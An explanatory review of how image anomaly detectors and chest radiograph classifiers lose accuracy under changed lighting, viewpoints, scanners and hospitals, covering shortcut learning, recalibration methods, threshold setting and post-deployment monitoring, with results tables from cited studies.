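Higher-resolution images help with small defects. When Baitieva and colleagues doubled the width and height of PatchCore's input, the share of good parts passed rose from 39% to 57% on a group of products with small defects, but only from 16.5% to 21% on VAD. Another method, Reverse Distillation, did worse on VAD at the higher resolution. Two methods trained on 1,000 images of defective VAD parts passed 12.5% and 21.3% of the good ones, no better than the best one-class methods. Both were older designs, so this result does not rule out a benefit from training on defect examples.

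### Comparing datasets and comparing conditions

Papers on this subject often contrast a near-perfect score on MVTec AD with a poor one on a newer dataset. PatchCore, for example, scores 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on AeBAD-S, a set of aero-engine blade photos that vary in background, lighting and viewpoint. But the blades and their defects also differ from anything in MVTec AD, so the 28-point gap combines the effect of the changed conditions with the difficulty of the task. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *SPARC*.

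AeBAD-S allows a better comparison because one of its four test groups has the same conditions as the training images. Diaz-Bone and colleagues list the AUROC of several methods on each group.

| Method | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| Reverse Distillation | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| MMR | 85.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% |
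| MiniMaxAD | 86.3% | 89.0% | 85.9% | 86.9% |

PatchCore scores 75.2% when the background, lighting and viewpoint match the training images, so about 24 points of the 28-point gap come from the blades being a harder task. New backgrounds and lighting make little difference to any of these methods. A new viewpoint lowers PatchCore's score by 15 points and Reverse Distillation's by more than ten, but doesn't lower MiniMaxAD's. The groups contain different pictures, so small score differences between them may reflect easier or harder defects.

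MVTec AD 2 shows the same pattern. Its eight categories, including drink cans, glass vials, walnuts and fabric, are each photographed under at least four kinds of lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* retrained one method on each dataset and obtained an AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2. Even under regular lighting, the method averaged only 68.2% on MVTec AD 2. Underexposure lowered this average by four points, and overexposure raised it by one. These differences are uncertain because each category had only 4 to 12 defect-free images per lighting condition.

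The overall 63.4% is lower than the average under any single kind of lighting. One likely reason is that the scores shift when the light changes, so a good part in one light gets a higher score than a defective part in another. Splitting the results by lighting hides this problem, but a factory that uses one threshold all day would still have it.

Viewpoint and lighting also interact, since a scratch may be visible only when light strikes it at a certain angle. To study this, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, placed 999 objects on a turntable and photographed each one from 12 angles under 10 lighting settings. The method Dinomaly scored 81.3% on their dataset, M²AD, compared with 99.6% on MVTec AD, though the two datasets again set different tasks. Before this scoring, the researchers had also removed about a quarter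 of the pictures of defects because a detector trained on labelled defects could not reliably find them. The score on all the pictures would probably be lower.

On the same dataset, Dinomaly's AUROC was 93.0% when it used all 120 pictures of each object, compared with 88.3% for single pictures at the same resolution. This suggests that a production line with time to rotate a part or switch between lamps can catch defects that one picture would miss.

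### New backgrounds on the same objects

Diaz-Bone and colleagues isolated the effect of the background by editing MVTec AD. They cut out the objects in ten categories and placed them on randomly chosen textures, keeping the defects and their labels. Six methods lost between 1.7 and 16 points according to the paper's text, or between 1.8 and 16.8 according to its table. The scores appear to measure how well a method separates defective pixels from normal ones, not defective parts from good ones.

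PatchCore's score fell from 98.2% to 89.1%. It lost the most on transistors (19 points) and capsules (18), and only about one point on hazelnuts. U-Flow, which learns how probable each patch's features are, lost 1.8 points on average, so a new background does not have to cause a large loss. The edited collection is meant to replace the whole of MVTec AD, so the training pictures may also have had new backgrounds. In that case, the experiment tests whether a method can learn to ignore varied backgrounds, which is easier than handling backgrounds that were absent from training.

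One remedy is to ignore everything outside the object. Diaz-Bone and colleagues did this with a segmentation model that finds the object's outline after a person has marked it in one or a few example pictures. Erasing the background from the anomaly maps raised MMR's AUROC on AeBAD-S from 84.7% to 85.8%. The outline needed a margin of 40 pixels, because a tight outline cut off fractures at the edge of a blade. Masking also hides missing components, because the space where a component should be counts as background and is erased.

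### The 2026 VAND challenge

The VAND workshop at the CVPR computer vision conference runs a yearly competition on MVTec AD 2. Its organisers keep the correct answers for two of the test sets private. One set has the same lighting as the training images, and the other shows the same scenes under a mixture of familiar and new lighting, so the difference between the two scores comes from the lighting. The 2026 rules required entries to use the same design and settings for all eight categories, because successful entries in 2025 had often used different ones for each.

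Entrants must mark the defective pixels, and they are scored on pixel-level F1. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the team's 2026 entry and several earlier methods. The MSFlow and Reverse Distillation figures come from *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the 2025 entry that SuperADD builds on.

| Method | Training lighting | Mixed lighting |
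|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Reverse Distillation | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| SuperAD (2025 entry) | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| ISVL (best of 2025) | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (2026 entry) | 57.4% | 54.4% |

MSFlow loses more than half its score when the lighting changes, but the recent entries lose only two to five points. Most of their remaining difficulty comes from the defects themselves. SuperADD scores 88% on fabric under the training lighting but 12% on cans, where the scratches are so fine that people can barely see them. It also tends not to detect missing pieces, such as the broken-off end of a wall plug. SuperAD sometimes marks bright reflections and air bubbles as defects.

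Like PatchCore, SuperAD and SuperADD use a memory bank. They get their features from DINOv2 and DINOv3, newer general-purpose networks trained without labels, and they work on much larger images. Their results suggest that comparing patches with stored examples is still a sound approach when the features are good.

Zhang and colleagues tuned their anomaly threshold on labelled test pictures that included defects, which a new production line would not have. Roming and colleagues used a method that a factory could apply before it had seen any defects. They set aside an eighth of the good training pictures, computed their anomaly maps, found the value that 95% of the pixels fell below, and multiplied it by a constant of about 1.3 to 1.5 to get the threshold.

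### Separate thresholds for each condition

A change in lighting can shift all the scores together, as the new camera did in the clinic example, and new thresholds can correct for that. It can also change how the scores rank the parts, which new thresholds can't fix, because good and defective parts become harder to separate even among pictures taken in the same light.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured the two separately. They used MVTec LOCO, a benchmark that includes logical defects, such as two pushpins in one compartment or a missing screw. They left some test pictures unchanged and used software to darken others by up to 60% or shrink the scene by up to 15%. The first column below is for unchanged pictures, the second averages the results for each altered condition tested on its own, and the third is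 for all the conditions mixed together.

| Method | Unchanged | Each condition alone | Conditions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% |

SALAD loses 34 points, and about 23 of them appear only when the conditions are mixed. A factory that measured its lighting and used a different threshold for each level could recover much of this loss. CSAD loses nearly 23 points within single conditions, and changing the threshold cannot recover them. The only simple protection for a system like CSAD is to keep the lamp and camera as they were during training.

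Efe and Temizel propose replacing the comparison with stored good parts. A language model generates a list of possible faults in a product, an image editor adds them to pictures of good parts, and people check the results. A classifier then learns to separate the edited pictures from the originals. Without training on darkened or shrunken pictures, it scored 93.2% on unchanged images and 92.5% on the mixture. The best conventional methods score a few points higher on unchanged images, so a factory with very steady lighting might still prefer one of those.

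### Adding variation to the training pictures

To handle changes in lighting, SuperADD multiplies the pixel values of its training pictures by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 before it fills the memory bank. In the two-feature example, the bank would also hold patches such as (5, 8) and (5, 12). The unscratched patch under the dim lamp, (5, 7), would be 1 away from the nearest entry, while the scratch would still be 2 away. But a dark stain that looked like (5, 8) would now match a stored good patch exactly. Training on more variation also makes a detector more tolerant of some defects that resemble that variation.

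SuperADD loses slightly less than SuperAD when the lighting changes (3.1 points against 4.6), but it is hard to say how much this step contributes because SuperADD also has a newer network and several other changes. In Efe and Temizel's experiments, adding brightness and zoom changes to the training raised the classifier's AUROC by 1.6 points on the mixed pictures and 1.7 on the unchanged ones, so it improved the classifier overall without making it more robust.

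Generated pictures can also add variation. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used a diffusion model to produce three pictures of good blades for every real one, which raised MMR's AUROC on AeBAD-S by 1.3 points. On MVTec AD, many of the generated "good" parts looked defective, and the pictures did not reliably help.

### Recalibrating with a few good parts

When a new batch arrives or somebody changes the lamp, workers can usually find a few parts that they know to be good. SPARC uses up to eight pictures of such parts to correct an existing detector without retraining its network. At each position on the grid, it calculates the average features μ of these pictures and the directions V in which they differ from one another. It then removes the differences along those directions from each new patch f:

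f′ = f − VVᵀ(f − μ)

It applies the same correction to the training features before the detector rebuilds its memory bank.

If two good parts under the new lamp have the features (5, 7) and (5, 9), they differ only in brightness, so SPARC removes brightness from the comparison. The dimmer light then no longer matters, and the scratch is still visible at a distance of 2. However, a stain that changed only the brightness would also go undetected. If both good parts had the features (5, 7), SPARC would have no difference to remove, and the dim light would still look like a defect. The calibration pictures must therefore include some of the variation that the factory wants to ignore.

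With eight pictures, PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD-S. Across the two datasets, seven detectors gained an average of 13.8 points. On two other datasets, whose test pictures had no deliberate change of conditions, the effects were small and sometimes negative.

These gains may be larger than a factory would see. The eight calibration pictures came from the same pool as the test pictures, and MVTec AD 2 shows the same scenes under several lights, so SPARC could calibrate on a scene that also appeared in the test. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with no scene shared between the calibration and test pictures. The gains in AUROC were smaller but still positive for most detectors, while the results for locating defects were mixed. The method also needs parts to be in the same place in every picture, because it makes a separate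 correction for each position.

### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the new pictures while it is in use. A common version changes batch normalisation, the step in which many networks rescale their internal values using averages and spreads recorded during training. The adapted network instead uses averages and spreads computed from the new pictures, or a blend of old and new.

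Han and colleagues gave this method the same eight good pictures as SPARC and tried both on three detectors, including PatchCore. On the two datasets with changed conditions, full replacement lowered AUROC by an average of 0.5 points, while blending raised it by 1.5 and SPARC by 12.9. Blending was slightly better than SPARC at locating the defects. The effect on AUROC may be weak because batch normalisation makes the same correction across the whole picture, whereas a moved lamp may brighten one side of a part and darken the other.

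Other kinds of test-time adaptation keep updating the network's weights as unlabelled pictures arrive. The comparison did not include them because these detectors use networks with fixed weights. They would also be risky in a factory, because if a worn tool put the same scratch on every part, the model could learn to treat the scratch as normal.

### Removing the effects of light and background in advance

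*NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) corrects for changes in lighting and background without pictures taken under the new conditions. It uses software to alter the brightness, contrast, colour or background in training pictures of good parts, and records how the features change. Out of 768 dimensions, it keeps the 16 main directions of change for lighting and the 16 for background, which it calls nuisance directions. The detector predicts the features of a good part and measures how far the actual features differ from the prediction. NFAD then removes the part of each difference that lies along the nuisance directions.

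NFAD's AUROC on AeBAD-S is 91.0%, well above the other methods in the paper's comparison. The same detector scores 86.7% without deleting the nuisance directions, so the deletion adds about four points. NFAD scores 95.6% with new backgrounds, 91.7% with new lighting and 86.0% with new viewpoints, compared with 90.6% when nothing has changed. Viewpoint is the only one of these changes that the software alterations did not imitate. The images were centre-cropped, so these figures do not cover defects near the edges.

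Defects also lie along the nuisance directions. On AeBAD-S, those 32 directions contain 42% of the squared size of the departures, for both defective and normal patches, compared with about 4% expected by chance. Deleting them therefore removes evidence of defects. The method still works because it shrinks the departures of defective and normal patches by about the same proportion, which leaves the contrast between them almost unchanged. The lost evidence matters more for marking a defect's exact position, so for that task Cao, Nghiem and colleagues keep the most localised quarter of the directions and delete only those that tend to vary across the whole picture.

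### Software changes and real ones

NFAD is the best evidence here that preparing for simulated changes can help with real ones, since it was trained on edited pictures and did well on real photographs of blades. Efe and Temizel are more cautious about their own results. They cite a warning from RobustAD, a benchmark of real changes in conditions, that robustness to synthetic shifts may not carry over to real ones. Training on the same alterations that a benchmark uses can also mean that the model has already seen the kinds of changes it is tested on. They therefore make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position.

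Baitieva and colleagues' data support the warning. They tested eight methods on three datasets altered with software, using changes such as blur, shadows and small rotations, and on AeBAD-S, whose changes are real. Reverse Distillation lost the most on the altered pictures, falling from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. On the real changes it lost only 3.7 points, the third-smallest loss. GLASS lost 30 points on the altered pictures and 17 on the real changes, where its loss was the largest. PatchCore lost the least on both. Across the eight methods, the two losses are weakly correlated (rank correlation about 0.4), though the two tests also used different products.

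A factory can do this without relying on software because it controls the lamp and the camera. It can photograph the same good and defective parts with the lamp turned down or the camera moved slightly, and count how many good parts still pass at the threshold it plans to use.

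## Chest radiographs: classifiers moved between hospitals

Developers of medical software can't control which X-ray machines hospitals use. The choice of machine can also depend on the patient, because staff use portable machines for people who are too ill to leave the ward. A chest radiograph (an X-ray of the chest) can therefore contain clues to how ill the patient is likely to be, apart from any signs of disease in the lungs. A classifier can learn to use these clues as shortcuts.

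### How a radiograph shows where it came from

For a standard chest radiograph, the patient stands facing the detector and the X-rays pass from back to front. Portable machines usually send them from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. Manufacturers process images differently, and hospitals may compress them differently for storage. Technicians also put a small metal marker in the picture to show the patient's left or right side, and its style varies between hospitals.

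*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well a model can identify where a radiograph was taken. The researchers collected 158,323 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained to name the source was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the marker would not have hidden the hospital.

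Another network, given only portable radiographs from Mount Sinai, correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two used different brands of scanner, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33% in the emergency department), so even a classifier built for one hospital could use differences between the scanners to help predict pneumonia.

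The way labels were extracted from radiologists' written reports also differed between hospitals. At NIH, software with handcrafted rules searched the reports for diseases. At Mount Sinai, software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility. People labelled the Indiana reports by hand. According to these labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this difference was real, since most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients and all of Indiana's were of outpatients.

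### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues then trained pneumonia classifiers on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC on test images from patients not in the training data.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
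| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Two classifiers, each trained at a single hospital, had AUCs that were 0.055 and 0.085 lower when tested on radiographs from the other's hospital. The drops were slightly smaller on radiographs from Indiana, but that test set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those drops could be due to chance.

The 0.931 for the classifier trained on both is misleading, because a rule that ignores the picture and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. In the hospitals' overall figures, about 91% of images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of images without it came from NIH. If you draw one image from each group, there is a 73% chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and the rule ranks these pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from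 the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time by chance. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86.

Within each hospital, the classifier trained on radiographs from both hospitals did about as well as the one trained there alone. Its drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore mostly the loss of an advantage unrelated to reading lungs. It scored higher in Indiana than the other two classifiers, although the small number of cases makes this uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885).

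To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals combined | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
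| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Classifiers that scored higher on the combined hospitals always scored lower in Indiana. Each Indiana score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the exact order may be partly due to chance, but the scores on the combined hospitals clearly rose with the imbalance and the Indiana scores did not.

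### COVID-19 detectors in 2020

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs very accurately. Many had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, whereas blur in the earlier example was only more common in scans of diseased patients.

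DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of dataset. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 radiographs, taken largely from figures in scientific papers, and their negative images came from NIH. Networks trained on this dataset lost half of their predictive performance when tested on a second one, from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out images from that dataset and badly on the first dataset. The Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region, but from separate collections that covered different periods and different numbers of hospitals.

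The team checked two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had a similar gap, so the size of the network was not the cause. The meaning of "positive" could also have differed between the datasets, since some infected people have normal-looking lungs. But this was unlikely to be the cause, because the gap persisted when the Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

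To look for the shortcuts, they first made saliency maps, which often highlighted the lungs but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. They then trained a generative network to turn negative images into ones that looked positive, and the reverse. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

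Both methods only suggest what a classifier may be using, so the third step was to edit the radiographs directly. In one test, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, few or none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

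Common remedies could not have fixed these detectors. One form of domain adaptation trains a network to ignore which collection an image came from, but if the collection always matches the diagnosis, the network must ignore the diagnosis too. Janizek says in an Allen School (2021) article about the research that such techniques work only when the association between collection and diagnosis is imperfect.

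Better data collection can avoid some of the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets and found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists. The three datasets curated by medical professionals did not have these two shortcuts, but they could still have others, such as differences in markers or patient position.

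External validation doesn't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays at both familiar and new hospitals. If sicker patients get front-to-back radiographs everywhere, a classifier can use the direction as a clue and still pass an external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube may do well at any hospital but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

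### How large the falls usually are

These two studies were set up in situations where shortcuts were likely, so they don't show what usually happens. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested 86 algorithms on outside data. The studies covered many kinds of scan and disease, and 70 of the 86 algorithms performed worse on the outside data. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* breaks the results down by the change in AUROC.

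| Change in AUROC on external data | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 24.4% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 24.4% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 46.5% |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3.5% |
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1.1% |

About half of the algorithms therefore kept their performance or came close. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less. The changes ranged from a 44% drop to a 4% improvement. A hospital that knows only that an algorithm did well in internal tests should expect a modest loss but cannot rule out a severe one. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with larger drops and found none.

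The true drops in performance may be larger than these reviews suggest, because researchers may be less likely to publish an algorithm that failed an external test. The external test can also be too easy. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* mentions an external set of breast ultrasound images that included very straightforward examples.

Better labels can also raise an external score. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained and tested on noisy labels might do better on an outside collection in which a doctor had picked and labelled clear examples. Suppose a classifier is perfect, but 10% of the images labelled "diseased" are really healthy and 10% of those labelled "healthy" are really diseased. AUROC measures how often the classifier ranks an image labelled "diseased" above one labelled "healthy". In 81% of such pairs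 both labels are right, and the classifier gets full credit. In 18% one label is wrong, so the two patients are really in the same state and the classifier gets credit half the time on average. In the remaining 1% both labels are wrong, and it gets no credit. Its AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, but it would be 1.00 at a hospital with correct labels.

By the same arithmetic, a fall may partly reflect worse labels at the new hospital. Radiologists could recheck a sample of the labels at both sites to estimate how much of the change comes from the labels. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says that training on more accurately labelled and less biased data can reduce shortcut learning, but that simply adding more data does not necessarily help.

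### Estimating the fall without outside images

A developer may have no images from another hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate the external score from the training hospital's data alone. They randomly shuffle the pixels of every image, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the proportions of dark and bright pixels. They then train a new model on the shuffled images. If this model beats guessing, brightness alone must predict the diagnosis, and the researchers assume that this link will not hold elsewhere. They subtract the shuffled model's advantage over guessing from the ordinary model's score:

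estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − (shuffled AUROC − 0.5)

The table gives their results for chest radiographs. MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and CheXpert from Stanford Hospital.

| Training data | External data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
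| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 images | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The estimate was closer to the actual score than the internal score was in the four cases with the largest falls. For the models trained on CheXpert, which lost only 0.02 or 0.03, the internal score was closer. The method is therefore more useful for warning of a large fall than for forecasting a small one. It also gives the same estimate for every new hospital, although the MIMIC-CXR model did better at NIH than on CheXpert.

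The main assumption is only partly true. Some diseases do change the brightness of a radiograph. Fluid around the lungs, for example, turns dark areas white. Subtracting this evidence makes the estimate too low, as it was in most of these cases. The estimate can also be too high, because shuffling destroys any shortcut that depends on position, such as the placement of the shoulders, so the method can miss it.

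Pooling data from different hospitals did not remove the shortcuts. Among the general chest datasets, the shuffled model scored highest (0.68) when trained on MIMIC-CXR and NIH together. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that a network may first identify which hospital an image came from and then apply that hospital's shortcuts, much as Zech and colleagues had found.

### Separating disease from a known confounder

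A confounder is a factor, such as the hospital or the patient's sex, that is linked to both the image and the diagnosis. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways to stop a classifier from using one. In their chest radiograph test, the classifier had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the confounder was sex. They selected CheXpert images so that 95% of the training images showed either men with an effusion or women without one.

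The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations until all four combinations are equally common. Here each rare image would appear about 19 times. Other methods change the network instead. Several of them split its internal description of an image into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and train it to minimise

classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

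D measures how much the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that dependence. One measure, distance correlation, compares the distances between images in one part with the distances between the same images in the other. Another, MINE, trains a second network to estimate how much information the two parts share. An adversarial method trains the network to make sex unpredictable from its description of the image, and has no second part.

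The researchers tested each method on a set with no link between sex and disease, and on one with the link reversed, so that most effusions were in women. The last column shows how often a simple classifier identified the patient's sex from the part meant for disease; 50% is ideal.

| Method | AUROC, no link | AUROC, link reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
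| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Ordinary training did slightly worse than guessing when the link was reversed. Rebalancing recovered almost all of the loss. The best methods scored 0.01 higher than rebalancing, which is well within the variation between training runs. Rebalancing alone would have been enough for accuracy on these images, although the best methods removed more information about sex, which might matter if the link were even stronger.

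All of these methods need someone to identify and label the confounder. Rebalancing also needs at least a few images of every combination. The 5% of exceptions were enough here, but the early COVID-19 datasets had none to repeat. Müller and Berens also did not test the chest radiograph classifiers at another hospital, where several confounders may change at once and some may be unknown.

### How evaluation choices change the conclusion

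Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, studied a popular public dataset of children's chest radiographs labelled normal or pneumonia. It has separate training and test sets, but some researchers combine the two and split them again at random. To see what this might hide, the team trained a classifier on properties of the image files, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, but not the images. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 99.2% on held-out files from the training set but 49.6% on the official test set, no better than guessing.

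File preparation therefore revealed the diagnosis in one set but not in the other. A random split would put files with the same telltale properties in both the training and test sets. This does not prove that image classifiers use the shortcut, since they receive resized pictures without the file size, but they could still pick up traces of the same processing in the pixels. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in brain scans, where file properties alone separated tumour from no tumour with 95.9% accuracy.

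In the paediatric study, the choice of network affected AUROC more than the paper reports. The paper gives a difference of only 0.026 between eight pretrained networks, less than the average change of 0.044 from retraining the whole network instead of only its last layer. But the scores in its table range from 0.893 to 0.974, a difference of 0.081. The paper has better evidence that the choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of network. Switching from a threshold of 0.5 to one chosen on validation images changed accuracy, again averaged over the two classes, by nine points on average, compared with a range of six points between the pretrained networks.

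Pretraining on ordinary photographs made a large difference. A small network trained from scratch scored 0.748, far below all eight pretrained networks, though it also had a simpler design. Networks pretrained on radiographs from many hospitals might do better still, but they would also have more chances to learn how each hospital's images look. Ong Ly and colleagues' results with pooled data are another reason to test such networks at a hospital that supplied none of the images.

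### Setting a threshold at the new hospital

For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose the threshold that detected about 95% of the pneumonia cases. With these thresholds, the Mount Sinai classifier correctly cleared 43% of the patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai, 17.5% at NIH and 9% in Indiana. It therefore flagged nearly everyone in Indiana, although its AUROC there was less than 0.05 lower than at Mount Sinai. The 9% is rough, because the threshold in Indiana depended on the one or two lowest-scoring of only 39 pneumonia cases.

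Keeping the old threshold can be worse, because the same score may correspond to a different risk at the new hospital. In a plot of actual against predicted risk, a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1. The Mount Sinai classifier had a slope of 0.047 at NIH, so when predicted risk rose by ten percentage points, actual risk rose by only about half a point. The NIH classifier had a slope of 10.4 at Mount Sinai, so it greatly understated the differences in risk between patients there.

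Setting a threshold properly can take many labelled images, especially where the disease is rare. Measuring a sensitivity of 95% to within about five percentage points requires roughly 73 patients with the disease. Finding that many would take about 210 randomly chosen radiographs at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate, but about 7,300 at Indiana's. A hospital where the disease is rare can search its records for extra cases, as long as it doesn't pick only the obvious ones.

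Vangala and colleagues tried a method that needs no local labels. They estimated what share of the new patients had pneumonia and set the threshold so that the classifier flagged that share. This raised accuracy from 78.7% with the validation threshold to 86.3%, close to the 87.0% with the best possible threshold. However, more than 60% of the test images showed pneumonia. Where only 1% of patients have the disease, flagging the top 1% of scores would miss many cases unless the classifier ranked patients almost perfectly. The method also needs a good estimate of the disease rate, which is hard to get when hospitals define pneumonia as differently as Mount Sinai and NIH did.

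### Monitoring after deployment

Performance can also change within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier that had an AUROC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic. Its AUROC was 0.67 on a second set of patients that extended to the start of 2022. The two periods overlapped, so time may not be the only reason for the drop. A single test before deployment would not have detected it.

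As with rejected photographs in eye screening, a hospital can track the share of radiographs that the classifier flags without having to label any itself. Breaking this share down by machine and department helps explain changes in it. If the share jumps on one scanner, a software update or a new setting is a likely cause, whereas a rise across the whole hospital in winter may mean more pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's reversed images would have been easy to overlook in a hospital-wide average.

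Another check is to rerun the classifier on a fixed set of labelled images after altering them to imitate a planned change in equipment or settings. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) did this with 21 CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images built from slices. A detector found 57 of 126 lung nodules in the original scans but only 33 when software imitated slices 5 mm thick. With noise added to imitate a lower X-ray dose, it found only four or five fewer nodules than in the original scans. The sample is very small and the changes were simulated, but a hospital could run such a test before changing its scanning protocol.

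Neither check measures the classifier's accuracy on current patients. That requires comparing its answers with diagnoses. Radiologists' routine reports can supply these diagnoses with little extra work, but they are not independent if the radiologist saw the classifier's answer first. A hospital can avoid this by hiding the answer for a random sample of patients until the radiologist has finished the report.

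## Saliency maps at a new hospital: can they warn of errors?

Comparing a classifier's answers with radiologists' reports shows a hospital how often the classifier is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the next patient. Saliency maps are a common way to try to warn doctors of individual errors. Software displays a heatmap beside each answer, marking the parts of the radiograph it identifies as the basis for that answer. This assumes that doctors will distrust an answer based on the wrong part. The maps have helped developers find faults in classifiers, but tests so far suggest that they are poor at revealing which individual answers are wrong.

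### Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP

Grad-CAM works on the last layers of a convolutional network. By then the network has reduced the radiograph to a coarse grid. Each cell holds one value per channel, and each channel responds to a learned pattern such as a texture. For each channel, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a finding would rise if the channel's values rose slightly, averaged over the grid. It multiplies the channel's values by this average, adds up the channels in each cell, and sets negative totals to zero. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the radiograph, but a 10 × 10 grid is too coarse to outline a small nodule.

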